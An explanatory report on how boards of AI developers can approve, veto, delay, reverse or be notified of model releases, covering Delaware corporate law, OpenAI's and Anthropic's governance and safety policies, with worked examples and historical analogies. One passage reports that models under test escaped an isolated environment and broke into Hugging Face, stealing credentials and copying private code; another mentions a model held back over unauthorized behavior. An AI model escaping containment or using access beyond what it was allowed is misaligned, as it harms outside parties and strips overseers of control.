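# Approval, veto, delay, reversal and notification: what a board can do about an AI release

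## What does a board normally decide about a product launch?

Releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model means making it available to people outside the team that built it. A developer may start with a few chosen testers, open the model to every customer, or publish its files for anyone to download. In most companies, the chief executive or someone who reports to the chief executive decides whether to release a model. The chief executive answers to the board of directors, which the law puts in overall charge of the corporation. The board may have to approve a release, may have the power to veto, delay or reverse it, or may only have to be notified. Corporate law does not require any of these arrangements for a product launch, so the board's role depends on what the company has agreed to or written into its own rules.

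Delaware law matters most because most large American companies are Delaware corporations, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT.

### What directors do and what they delegate

By default, the stockholders elect the directors. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter also allows holders of a majority of the voting shares to remove them, in most cases without giving a reason. The board selects and oversees the chief executive and the rest of the leadership team, who hire and manage the employees, as Anthropic explained in a 2023 account of its governance.

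A company can change who elects its board by giving one class of stock the right to choose particular directors, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done. OpenAI's business is a for-profit company, and its nonprofit parent alone appoints the directors, on terms recorded in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes for the remaining seats, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

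Directors get their authority from section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, under which the business and affairs of a corporation "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless the statute or the corporation's charter provides otherwise. The words "or under the direction of" allow a board to run the company through other people, and the exception allows a charter to give some of the board's power to others. Stockholders have no right to manage the business themselves, which the law textbook Open Casebook stresses because people often assume they do.

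The board delegates mostly to officers, above all the chief executive, whose duties are set by the bylaws (the company's standing internal rules) or by board resolutions. The board can also delegate to a committee of its own members. In any company formed since July 1996, such a committee may exercise nearly all the board's powers, though it cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that by statute require a stockholder vote. A board could therefore give three of its directors all its authority over model releases. Only directors can sit on such a committee. A panel of safety staff that reviews models before launch may have great influence, but it is part of management and gets its authority from management.

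Management decides whether to launch a product unless that decision has been assigned to the board. In *In re Caremark Intern. Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery observed that most corporate decisions never come to the directors' attention. It said the law requires board authorization only for the most significant acts, such as mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. According to Hamermesh and Strine (2017), managers gained broad discretion to innovate and enter new product lines when general corporation statutes replaced charters that legislatures granted company by company. The exceptions were conflicts of interest and fundamental transactions.

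Some AI releases arguably amount to a fundamental change in business. One example might be a developer that had only sold access to its models and then gave its best one away. But the court in *Caremark* offered no test for such a change, and the argument looks weak for the next model in a series the company already sells.

The board still has final authority over a launch. Officers work under its direction, so it can ask to review a planned launch, forbid it, or replace a chief executive who insists on it. But the launch goes ahead unless the board learns of it in time and enough directors agree to act at a valid meeting or consent in writing. When directors review a release, the law fully protects them in relying in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. In practice, this means relying on test results from the organization that wants to release the model.

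### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations, which changes what their directors may consider when a release does reach them. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only so far as that serves the stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter instead requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The Court of Chancery recognized this difference in 2026, when it held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not pursue the highest price in a sale, according to Law360's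 *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026).

The balancing duty gives directors latitude over AI releases but does little to compel them. Anthropic's 2023 account used the decision whether to deploy a particular system as its example of this latitude. A director meets the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. That standard would protect a board that held a model back at great cost, and most boards that released one. Only stockholders, not members of the public, can sue over the balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 for 20 November 2026, which put the threshold at Anthropic at about 22,500 shares.

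OpenAI's for-profit company has a stricter rule in its charter. On safety and security issues, its directors must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the stockholders' financial interests.

### Where a right over releases can be written

A company that wants its board, or anyone else, to have firmer control over releases has to write that right into a document. The document it chooses determines who can later take the right away and who can go to court over it.

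An internal policy, such as a launch checklist with a line for the board's sign-off, is the easiest to write. Management normally drafts it and can change it, and an employee who ignores it answers to a manager.

AI developers' safety frameworks began as policies of this sort. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and on using the results to decide whether to release them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, according to *Update* (2026) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. *Update* also shows how loosely a company can follow its own policy. OpenAI undertook to review the framework at least once a year, yet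 in September 2026 the text was 17 months old and predated the company's present structure. A statute can add the outside enforcement that a policy lacks. Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its published framework risks penalties. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with that law and the European Union's code of practice.

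A board resolution is a formal decision of the directors. It binds the officers, and the board can enforce it by overruling or dismissing them. It hardly binds the board itself, because the directors who passed it can repeal it at their next meeting. If a committee gets its powers from a resolution, the board can withdraw them in the same way.

Bylaws are harder to change because the board may not control them alone. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, the stockholders of a company that has sold stock can always amend the bylaws, but the directors can do so only if the charter also gives them that power. Suits to enforce the bylaws or the charter can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court. The plaintiff is usually a stockholder, and users of the product or bystanders it harms have no such claim.

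The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the company's founding document and overrides the bylaws. It can define and limit the directors' powers. It can also make a provision depend on an outside fact, including a determination by any person or body, so a charter could in principle forbid a release until an independent evaluator had reached a stated finding. Changing a charter generally takes both a board resolution and a majority of the outstanding voting stock, under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter. If the change would damage the special rights of one class of stock, a majority of that class must also agree. The charter therefore suits a right that belongs to a particular holder. Anthropic's trustees, for example, have a charter right to advance notice of certain key board actions, according to the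 Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

A company can also grant the right by contract. The parties can then change it by agreement, and either can sue if the other breaks it. For some time it was unclear how far a Delaware company could sign away its board's discretion this way. In the 2024 *Moelis* case, Vice Chancellor Laster of the Court of Chancery held that section 141(a) prevailed over common market practice. According to Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations*, the legislature responded in less than six months by adding section 122(18). That section, in the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter, allows a company to promise a stockholder not to take specified actions without the consent of a named person or body. The promise is unenforceable against the company if it conflicts with the charter.

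Lastly, a company can make binding commitments to a regulator. OpenAI did this in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing its restructuring. Its memorandum with California ends only if both sides agree in writing, and disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the attorney general has standing that ordinary members of the public lack.

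These instruments can support one another, and OpenAI uses several at once. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the group, but it is a committee of the nonprofit's board, and the for-profit company releases the models. A committee can exercise only the powers of its own board. The California Attorney General's memorandum therefore records a plan for a contract between the two companies that would give the committee an effective approval right over the for-profit's safety and security actions. The committee's basic authority comes from the nonprofit board's written consent of September 2024, and its power to halt releases will continue, according to the memorandum.

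The layers are less independent than they appear because nearly the same people are on both sides of the contract. Not For Private Gain found that, as of September 2026, only one director, the committee's chair, sat on the nonprofit's board but not the for-profit's. The memorandum also allows for changes to the committee's authority. The nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change, but the memorandum doesn't specify how many days' notice or require his consent.

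### The stages of a release

A board's right over "releases" also depends on which events count as a release. Developers make a model available in stages, and may skip some of them.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The team building it | Stop the run or delete the model |
| Internal use | The company's staff and its own software agents | Switch it off |
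| Limited outside access | Testers or customers whom the developer picks | Close their accounts |
| General availability | Anyone who signs up | Withdraw the service |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads a copy | Nothing about copies already taken |

A rule that covers releases will often first apply at the third row. That can be too late for AI models, which can do damage before release, whereas most products, such as cars, injure few people before they are sold. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing, at least one of them unreleased, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 software agents took part, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. The decisions that mattered had come earlier and were about how to test the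 models, how closely to monitor them, and whether to resume after the first signs of trouble. A board with the right to approve only launches would not have voted on any of them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models in internal use and calls for a halt to further development once a model reaches a critical level of capability. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which exposes the company to penalties under SB 53, applies largely to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. California's power to punish is therefore weakest before external deployment, when the Hugging Face incident began.

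The last row of the table raises a different difficulty, because a board that wants to stop the release of a model's weights has to act before they are uploaded. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's help or permission. If a company offers a model only through its own servers, it can withdraw the model on the day the board objects. After the company has published the weights, the board can order the files off the website, but other people will keep running and modifying their copies, including versions with the safeguards removed.

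## How do approval, veto, delay, reversal and notification differ?

The five rights differ mainly in what happens to a planned release if the board does nothing. Under an approval right, the release must wait until the board says yes. Under a veto, the release goes ahead unless the board says no before launch. A power to delay lets the board hold a release for a set time, or until the company meets a condition such as finishing a round of tests. A reversal right lets the board overturn management's decision to release. Before launch this is almost the same as a veto, but after launch it means withdrawing a model that people already use. Under a notification right, management must tell the board its decision. The board can object, but management can still launch the model.

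| Right | Who must act | When | If nobody acts | How long the effect lasts | What the holder must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The board, to allow the release | Before launch | The model stays unreleased | Until the board says yes | Enough to judge the model fit for release |
| Veto | The board, to stop the release | Between notice and launch | The release goes ahead | Indefinitely, unless management may propose the release again | That a release is coming, and a reason to stop it |
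| Delay | The board, to postpone the release | Before launch | The release goes ahead on schedule | Until the time runs out or the company meets the condition | That a release is coming, and what still needs checking |
| Reversal | The board, to overturn the decision | After management decides, before or after launch | The decision stands | From the reversal onward; earlier harm remains | Why the decision was wrong, which after launch means how the model behaves in use |
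| Notification | Management, to inform the holder | At the time the rule sets | The release goes ahead, in breach of the rule | No direct effect on the release | Nothing beforehand, since the notice supplies the information |

One body can hold several of these rights, including both notification and delay. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), for example, said that company leaders would brief the Safety and Security Committee on major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release over safety concerns.

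The default also affects how hard management tries to inform the board. Managers who need the board's approval have a reason to answer directors' questions quickly. If a release goes ahead unless the board vetoes it, managers are more likely to get their launch when directors hear little about it.

American drug law has used both a veto and an approval right. Under a 1938 act, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a veto with a deadline. A manufacturer had to apply to the agency before selling a new drug, and the application took effect after 60 days unless the agency intervened, according to an FDA account of the law. In 1962 Congress amended the law so that no new drug could go on sale until the agency specifically approved it. The same amendments required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*), so it is hard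 to tell how much of the later improvement in drug safety came from the switch to approval alone.

The British Parliament has a similar set of rights over secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an act of Parliament. According to the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation*, about 25% of these rules need Parliament's approval. Most of the others become law unless Parliament votes them down, usually within 40 days. Ministers often sign these rules before Parliament sees them, so Parliament's power is partly a veto and partly a reversal right. The "draft negative" procedure is closer to a veto before launch. The *Delegated legislation glossary* explains that the minister first submits a draft, and Parliament is taken to consent unless it rejects the draft within 40 days. For a small share of rules, ministers at most have to present the text to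 Parliament, which amounts to notification.

The House of Commons hardly ever blocks a rule, whether the rule needs its approval or takes effect unless it objects. It last refused to approve a rule in 1978 and last vetoed one in 1979. A government usually has a majority in the Commons, so it can win approval for its rules and defeat attempts to veto them. A chief executive with a loyal board would be in much the same position, whether the board had a right of approval or a veto.

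### How one right turns into another

A power to delay works as a veto if the board can keep renewing it, as the FDA could with the sleeping pill thalidomide. The drug company Merrell applied to sell it in September 1960, when a drug still won approval automatically if the FDA did not respond within 60 days. In recollections published by the FDA, Frances Kelsey, the medical officer on the case, explained that this held even if the staff forgot the deadline, which she understood had happened once. But the agency could also reply that an application was incomplete, and the company then had to send more evidence and wait again.

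Kelsey and her colleagues did this repeatedly. They first objected that many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients taking the drug, and the agency asked for more proof of safety. It then asked what the drug might do in pregnancy. Merrell had hoped to be selling thalidomide by Christmas 1960, but still couldn't sell it a year later. In November 1961 the company told the agency that the drug's German maker was withdrawing it over a possible link with birth defects. The agency's power to object within 60 days had kept the drug off the market for 18 months by the time Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

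The agency did have to give specific reasons each time, so its power was weaker than an outright veto. A company that gives its board a power to delay can likewise cap the number of extensions or require fresh grounds for each one. If the delay lasts until the company meets a condition, and the board decides whether that has happened, the board can hold a model back for as long as it remains unconvinced. If management decides instead, it can end the delay itself.

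Requests for information can have the same effect as a formal delay. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Not For Private Gain also quotes him as saying that on many other occasions the committee delayed a model by asking for more data before its final review. Such requests cause a delay only if management waits for the answers, as it must when it needs the committee's approval. If the committee had only a right to be notified, management could launch the model and answer the questions afterwards.

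A board can't use a veto without advance notice. If it learns of a release on launch day, it has no time to stop it, and if it learns a day earlier, it may have no time to examine the model. The board also needs a chance to vote. Any member of the House of Commons can propose to annul a rule, but the government doesn't have to find time for a debate, according to the Institute for Government. A chief executive who controls the board's agenda could block a vote in the same way.

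A board that is notified of every launch may still not learn that a product was distributed earlier. While the FDA was holding up the sale of thalidomide, Merrell supplied the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for what the company described as research. Kelsey recalled that Merrell had told the FDA about only 30 or 40 of these doctors, and that the agency did not learn of the rest until after the company had withdrawn its application. The FDA later linked ten cases of severe limb defects to the research supplies. An AI developer could likewise give a model to thousands of people it called testers while its board was still deciding whether to allow the launch.

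A reversal right can come close to an approval right if reversal is the default. The UK Parliament's *Made affirmative* describes a procedure in which a rule usually takes effect at once but lapses unless Parliament approves it within a set period, usually 28 or 40 days. Ministers used this procedure for coronavirus lockdown rules. A company could allow an urgent release on the condition that it withdraws the model after 28 days unless the board has approved it. If the board did nothing, the release would still end, but only after people had used the model for four weeks.

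### Where each right falls in a decision

The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided a decision into four steps: initiation (making a proposal), ratification (choosing which proposals to carry out), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring how well the decision makers did and rewarding them accordingly). They called initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argued that when managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, organizations survive by giving decision management and decision control to different people. At the top of such organizations, a board ratifies and monitors the important decisions.

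An approval right gives the board full control over ratification. A veto gives it only partial control, because management's decision stands unless the board objects. A power to delay suspends ratification, or implementation if management has already made its decision. Notification gives the board no part in ratification, but it supplies information for monitoring, which the board can use later when it sets the chief executive's pay or considers a dismissal.

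Reversal after launch is harder to classify in Fama and Jensen's terms. It begins with monitoring, but they used that word for judging managers, and withdrawing a product is a new decision. The board has to initiate the withdrawal at short notice, a step Fama and Jensen would normally leave to managers, then ratify it and rely on management to carry it out. The other four rights leave initiation to management. A board can reject a model, but none of the five rights allows it to have a safer one built.

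Fama and Jensen explained how organizations protect investors from managers, but an unsafe AI release may mostly harm other people. Investors may want the launch as much as the managers do. Separating ratification from initiation then ensures that someone else reviews the decision, but that person may have the same reasons to approve it.

Directors also need information that is hard to pass on. For this reason, Fama and Jensen expected a large company's board to include several top managers. They also expected the board to ask lower-level managers how the top ones were performing. At an AI developer, the staff who tested a model probably know the most about its dangers. How much the directors learn from them affects how many releases the board can examine properly and how many faults it finds.

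### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of proposed releases are unsafe. The board properly examines a random 80% of proposals, detects 70% of the unsafe ones it examines, and never mistakes a safe release for an unsafe one. It therefore detects 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of all unsafe releases.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Unsafe launches, as a share of all proposals | Safe releases held back, as a share of all proposals |
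|---|---|---|
| No right | 10% | None |
| Notification, if management heeds half the objections | 0.1 × (1 − 0.28) = 7.2% | None |
| Veto | 0.1 × (1 − 0.56) = 4.4% | None |
| Approval, if the board holds back what it has not examined | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 2.4% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% |
| Approval, if the board approves what it has not examined | 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 4.4% | None |

The board is equally skilled and diligent in every row. Under both the veto and the stricter kind of approval, it stops the 5.6% of proposals that it knows to be unsafe and wrongly passes another 2.4% after examining them. The two differ only in the fifth of proposals that nobody examined. Unsafe releases in that group make up 2% of all proposals, and a veto lets them through while the stricter kind of approval holds them back.

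The approval right also holds back safe releases amounting to 18% of all proposals, because nobody examined them. The board stops nine safe releases for each additional unsafe one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the models can do. For routine chatbot updates, nine needless delays may well do more harm than one bad launch. The delays are much easier to justify if an unsafe release could help someone make a biological weapon. The board would also stop fewer safe releases for each additional unsafe one if the unexamined proposals were riskier than average, for instance because managers rushed their most doubtful models past the board.

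A company may not tolerate an 18% rate of needless delay for long, and the directors would come under pressure to approve releases they had not examined. If they did, unsafe launches would rise to 4.4%, the same rate as under a veto (last row of the table). The board would keep its formal right to decide, but that right would no longer give it more control than a veto.

When an overloaded board examines fewer proposals, unsafe launches rise under a veto but fall under strict approval, which holds back more safe releases. If the board examined only 40% of proposals, unsafe launches under a veto would rise to 7.2%, which is no better than under a notification right held by a board that examines 80% and persuades management half the time. Under strict approval, unsafe launches would fall to 1.2%, but the board would be holding back safe releases amounting to 54% of all proposals.

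Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, gave the general theory behind this trade-off. In their model, an organization chooses among good and bad projects, and its reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer passes a good project with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with the lower probability *p*₂. If two reviewers must both say yes, the chances fall to *p*₁² and *p*₂². The organization accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. With a share *a* of good projects, a gain *x*₁ from each good one and a loss *x*₂ from each bad one, requiring both approvals does better than accepting either one when

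*a* *x*₁ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) < (1 − *a*) *x*₂ *p*₂(1 − *p*₂).

For projects on which the reviewers disagree, the left side is the expected gain from the good ones and the right side is the expected loss from the bad ones. A second review is therefore worth more when bad projects are common or when their harm is large relative to the benefits of good ones.

In this model, the second reviewer examines every project that the first one passes, so an approval right and a veto do not differ. In the invented example, a board that examined everything would let through 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% under either right. Real boards do not examine everything, so the default matters. Sah and Stiglitz also noted that anyone with a right to intervene needs the information to use it well. Their basic model leaves out the time that each extra level of review takes.

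Real reviewers sometimes reject good projects, an error that their model includes but the example above leaves out. If the board wrongly objected to 5% of the safe releases it examined, it would stop another 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 3.6% of proposals under either approval or a veto. Under notification, management would ignore half of these mistaken objections, reducing the figure to 1.8%, so a weaker right limits the damage from a bad board as well as the benefit from a good one.

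### What a delay adds

A power to delay can help a board examine more proposals. Suppose the board in the example has a veto and can also postpone any release it has not yet examined. If it eventually examines every postponed release, unsafe launches fall from 4.4% to 3%. If it examines only half of them, unsafe launches fall to 3.7%. A fifth of proposals would be postponed awaiting examination, but no safe release would be permanently blocked.

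Extra time may also improve the board's examination. If the board examined every proposal and its detection rate rose from 70% to 80%, unsafe launches would fall to 2%, below the 2.4% under strict approval. However, if the board can only delay a launch, and only once, it still has to persuade management. If it examined every proposal with a 70% detection rate and management heeded half of its objections, unsafe launches would be 6.5%.

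OpenAI used delay in two different ways in 2026. In August it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had critical abilities in cyberattack, and said it would scale up testing and security before any release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This delay gave the company time to find out more. In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Because OpenAI had already found a problem, the second delay amounted to a refusal to release the model until the company fixed it.

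### Why reversal depends on time

The number of unsafe launches is a poor measure of a board's right to reverse releases, because the harm has already begun when the board acts. In 1937 an American company sent out 633 crates of a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, without testing whether it was poisonous. Reports of deaths arrived about a month later. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the drug, and they recovered all 234 gallons that remained. By then more than 100 people had died, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI models.

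A better measure is how long people were exposed to the product. In the invented example, a board that could act only after launch would let out all 100 unsafe models in every 1,000 proposals. If it later detected 56 of them and withdrew each after 30 days, their total exposure would be 1,680 days. If it withdrew each after two days, the total would be 112. The slower board would reverse the same number of releases but allow 15 times as much exposure. The other 44 models would stay on the market in either case, although real use might reveal some faults that testing had missed.

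The length of exposure depends on how quickly the company notices the harm, the board decides, and the company carries out the withdrawal. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its Mythos model and a companion model offline under an emergency export control directive (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Noticing the harm can take longer. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and found out only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly.

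Deciding to reverse an approval can also be slow. Kelsey recalled that withdrawing a drug's approval was a tedious procedure, so it was better to settle every known problem before granting it. A board would face a similar difficulty if customers had already built products on a model it wanted to withdraw.

A company cannot recall published weights, so its board cannot set an end date for exposure to them. In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed publishing a model's weights to run more safety tests, having already postponed the launch once that summer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the inability to recall weights as a reason for caution in a post that Awesome Capital's *OpenAI CEO* (2025) reproduced.

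## Who must say yes before a model is released?

At most leading AI developers, a release needs approval from an executive or a staff committee. Directors have a vote only in special cases. Even where a rule requires approval, someone first has to decide whether the rule covers the release, and events at OpenAI show how much can depend on that decision.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, when Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and had begun to build products on its models. It was a review body with members from both companies, not a board of directors. In an October 2023 account of its AI safety policies, Microsoft explained that the safety board had to review any model that reached capability levels agreed by the two companies before the model's first release or use in a product.

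Microsoft's account listed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, among the models reviewed. But Microsoft had already tested an early version on Bing users in India without the safety board's approval. Kevin Roose reported the allegation in *The New York Times* in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Kokotajlo also said that the board, after learning of the test, did nothing to stop the wider launch.

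OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missed approval by chance. According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, an employee told one of them about it in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Altman had not mentioned it during the meeting.

Hagey describes two further disputes. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. In 2023, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of the model, did not need the safety board's review. Murati asked Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, who was unsure where Altman had got that impression. Murati testified in the 2026 trial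 of *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's suit over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins, that the two men's accounts did not match.

Altman may have misunderstood the lawyers, but a misunderstanding could have done as much damage as a false statement. If Murati had not checked, GPT-4 Turbo could have launched without a review, and the safety board might not have known that anyone had considered the question. An approval right protects only against releases that someone submits for approval. Any other release goes ahead by default, as it would under a veto.

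In the invented example above, strict approval let through 24 unsafe models in every 1,000 proposals, compared with 44 under a veto. If management treated a tenth of all proposals as exempt and launched them without review, unsafe launches would rise to about 32, assuming the exempt models were as risky as the others. If they were twice as risky, perhaps because managers are keenest to avoid review of their most doubtful models, the figure would be about 39, and strict approval would lose most of its advantage over a veto.

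A company can narrow this gap by tying the rule to an event that leaves little to interpret, such as the first use of a new model by anyone outside the company. It can also let the approving body decide what falls within its remit. But reviewers will receive many harmless updates if the rule covers every new model, and a body that sets its own remit needs to hear about releases that management considers exempt.

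### Anthropic's policy before 2026

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, as the first safety framework of its kind from any AI company. The early policy relied on tests specified in advance. Version 2.0 dropped that approach in October 2024 because, Anthropic said, its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The company instead had to make a case that each model was far enough from a dangerous level of capability, and executives judged whether the case was good enough.

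Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), when a model was notably more capable than the last fully tested one, staff tested it and wrote a report on what it could do. If they could not show that it was safely below a threshold, the company had to strengthen its safeguards, and staff wrote a second report on those. Each report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decided whether the evidence was sufficient and whether to deploy the model.

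If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer chose to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward", but neither body had to agree. The directors could still have used their general authority over the officers to stop a launch, but the policy gave them no set time to do so. It also left any unintended ambiguity in its wording to the judgment of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, so the people who made release decisions also interpreted the rules for those decisions.

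### The rules now in force

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. The new version replaced the reports on particular models with a Risk Report, published every three to six months, that covers all the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Anthropic had amended the policy four more times by July. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

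Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) divides the approvals as follows.

| Decision | Who approves | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model | Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy gives the board and the trust no vote |
| An ordinary Risk Report, and the plans that follow from it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | They inform the board and the trust afterwards |
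| A Risk Report where marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead | Board and trust | Staff draft the report and other staff comment on it |
| The choice of outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Trust | The company consults the board |
| A change to the policy | Board | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose it, and the company consults the trust |

If Anthropic releases a model between two Risk Reports and judges it significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. It does not have to ask the directors. The approval the policy requires for an ordinary launch therefore comes from a staff member the company appoints.

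The board's strongest regular power is over the policy, through which it can set in advance the conditions a release must meet. Some changes to the policy have been large. Until 2026 it contained what most readers took to be a promise to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptably low, but version 3.0 removed it. Williams and Freund thought the removal made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, although they had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they came to view the new policy more favorably as they studied it. Under version 2.2, a change of this kind required the board's approval but only consultation with the trust.

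Management still controls which changes reach the board, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them. In Fama and Jensen's terms, management initiates decisions and the directors ratify them. The company can also publish a new version of the policy as late as the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object to a relaxed rule before a model launches under it.

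Williams and Freund suggested a stricter rule requiring the board to approve any model above a certain level of capability before Anthropic deployed it. They expected this to be a fairly small burden and to make the company meaningfully more accountable. Version 3.4 does not include this rule.

### When marginal risk brings in the board and the trust

The board and the trust do have an approval right in one case, which concerns marginal risk, the danger that a company's model adds to what other developers' models already pose. Suppose four companies have models that could each give a terrorist the same help with a biological weapon. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would hardly reduce the danger, because the terrorist could use another. If all four reason this way, all four models stay available and the total risk stays high.

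Anthropic accepts this reasoning within limits. It argues in its policy that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument predates 2026. A footnote in version 2.2 already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund thought that keeping both the promise to pause and this exception would give the company a perverse incentive to understate its marginal contribution.

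Version 3 openly allows the argument, but if marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This gives the trust a direct say on risk that it lacks for ordinary releases, and it involves people outside management when competitive pressure is likely to be strongest.

Version 3.4 requires approval by the board and the trust only when the argument from marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. If the company relies "partly" on that argument and considers the industry's overall risk high, it must publish extra analysis, including a comparison with competitors and an account of what it has done to warn the public, but it doesn't need approval unless the role is major. Williams and Freund's summary of version 3.0 describes a broader approval rule, which applies whenever a decision rests "partly" on marginal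 risk.

The policy does not define "major", and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls about how to interpret it. As with GPT-4 Turbo, a person whose decision might need higher approval has a large part in deciding whether it does. An executive who wanted to avoid the vote could also argue that a model's absolute risk was low, and would then not need to mention competitors.

Anthropic's directors are better placed to notice this than OpenAI's were in 2022. They and the trustees receive every Risk Report, along with the internal criticism of it, so they can see what the argument for going ahead depends on. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted final report. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board hears about these staff reports every quarter, or promptly if the company substantiates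 one that involves a material safety risk.

The effect of a refusal is less clear. The board and the trust vote on a report, not on a launch, and the report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Some of those models will have been in use for months, and the policy does not require Anthropic to withdraw them if the report is not approved. The rule can work as a right to approve a model before it is deployed, but for models already in use it is closer to a right of reversal, with no stated procedure for using it.

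thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the rewrite, counted "veto points" for executives, the board and the trust on big advances in capability among the parts of the policy that matter most. The same commentary called the policy a plan of action and not a set of commitments. On the board and the trust, the text now in force is more limited than that description. However large an advance is, the two bodies get a vote only if marginal risk is a major part of the case for proceeding.

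### What the trust can do through outside reviewers

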